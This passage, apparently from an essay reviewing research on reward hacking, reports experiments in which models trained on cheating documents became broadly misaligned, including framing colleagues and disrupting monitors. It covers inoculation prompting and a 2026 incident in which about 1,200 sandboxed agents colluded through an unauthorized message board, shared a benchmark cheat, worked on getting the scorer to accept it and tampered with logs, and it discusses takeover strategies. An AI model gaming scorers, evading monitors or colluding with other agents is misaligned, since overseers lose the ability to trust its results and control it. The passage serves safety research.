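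Olmo 32B and gpt-oss-120b became more misaligned after training on documents about cheating, before any reinforcement learning, which MacDiarmid and colleagues hadn't seen in their model. When Golechha and colleagues accidentally combined the documents with the prompt, one Olmo 7B run framed a colleague 71% of the time, but gpt-oss-120b became less misaligned. They conclude that cheating appeared consistently but broader misalignment didn't.

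These results support the idea that rewarding one kind of misconduct can encourage others. They provide less evidence about control of the feedback. Of the behaviors tested, disrupting a monitor is the closest to a takeover, and it happened in at most 15% of cases in these four runs. A model can also disrupt a monitor within a single scenario, without planning to keep power or needing to defend it.

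### Asking for the cheat

When cheating would teach a model to defy its developers, they might prevent this by permitting the cheating. *Inoculation Prompting*, by Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues, proposes this for cases where better grading would be too expensive or impossible. The developers instruct the model to misbehave during training, for example by asking it to pass the tests by any means, and remove the instruction afterward. A model that cheats under this instruction is doing what its developers asked, so rewarding the cheating doesn't have to strengthen disobedience.

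If this works, it could also reduce the pressure to conceal cheating, because developers wouldn't need to punish cheating they had requested. Anthropic reported good results with it. The replication by Golechha and colleagues is less encouraging. One reader noticed that a prompt asking the model to hack produced the highest average misalignment of those tried, but didn't want to conclude much from this because the rates were low on every test except framing a colleague and the error bars were fairly wide. Redwood Research suggests adding a smaller amount of training without the instruction, on tasks where developers trust the grading, so they don't rely entirely on the model behaving well once the instruction is gone.

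### Twelve hundred agents and one scorer

In the Hugging Face incident of July 2026, agents made a much more organized effort to control a grade than in any of these experiments. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt investigated the incident over six days at OpenAI in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). Cotra's essay had predicted that models would try to control their feedback.

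Greenblatt (2026), in a summary with the same title, reports that about 1,200 agents took part between July 7 and 13. They worked in separate sandboxes, closed environments meant to contain them, but communicated through an unauthorized message board. Within four hours they had a cheat that worked on every task in their hacking benchmark, ExploitGym. They then spent days collaborating on ways to make the scorer accept their cheats, and tried to tamper with logs.

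The cooperation counts against the hope that separate agents would each look after only their own reward. An agent gives up little by sharing a cheat, so the incident doesn't show that agents would make sacrifices for each other. But a takeover by many short-lived agents would need this kind of coordination, and here it arose without anyone arranging it.

The agents' efforts still differ from the takeover that Cotra described in 2022. They were trying to get a scorer to accept their answers, and once it did, they would be finished. A bid for lasting control would mean keeping hold of the scorer after people had noticed, or giving up points now to control the scoring later. Cohen expects an agent that wants long-term reward to avoid tampering that people would notice until it can win, because a failed attempt would get it shut down. The incident therefore looks more like the visible kind of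 reward-seeking than the patient kind, and it doesn't show how common the patient kind is.

Cotra nevertheless considers the attack very serious. In Planned Obsolescence's *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, she calls it a major warning shot and possibly the last one we will get. She felt it was more than halfway from the cheating known six months earlier to a full AI takeover. One reader asked how the rest would happen and listed routes such as a sudden robot coup or a threat to release a biological agent, most of which seemed unlikely to be available within another six months. Another thought the agents might simply have been trying very hard to complete their task and found that hiding information and influencing the evaluator helped. If so, they didn't need to want approval for its own sake, but people would still have to keep the scorer out of the agents' reach.
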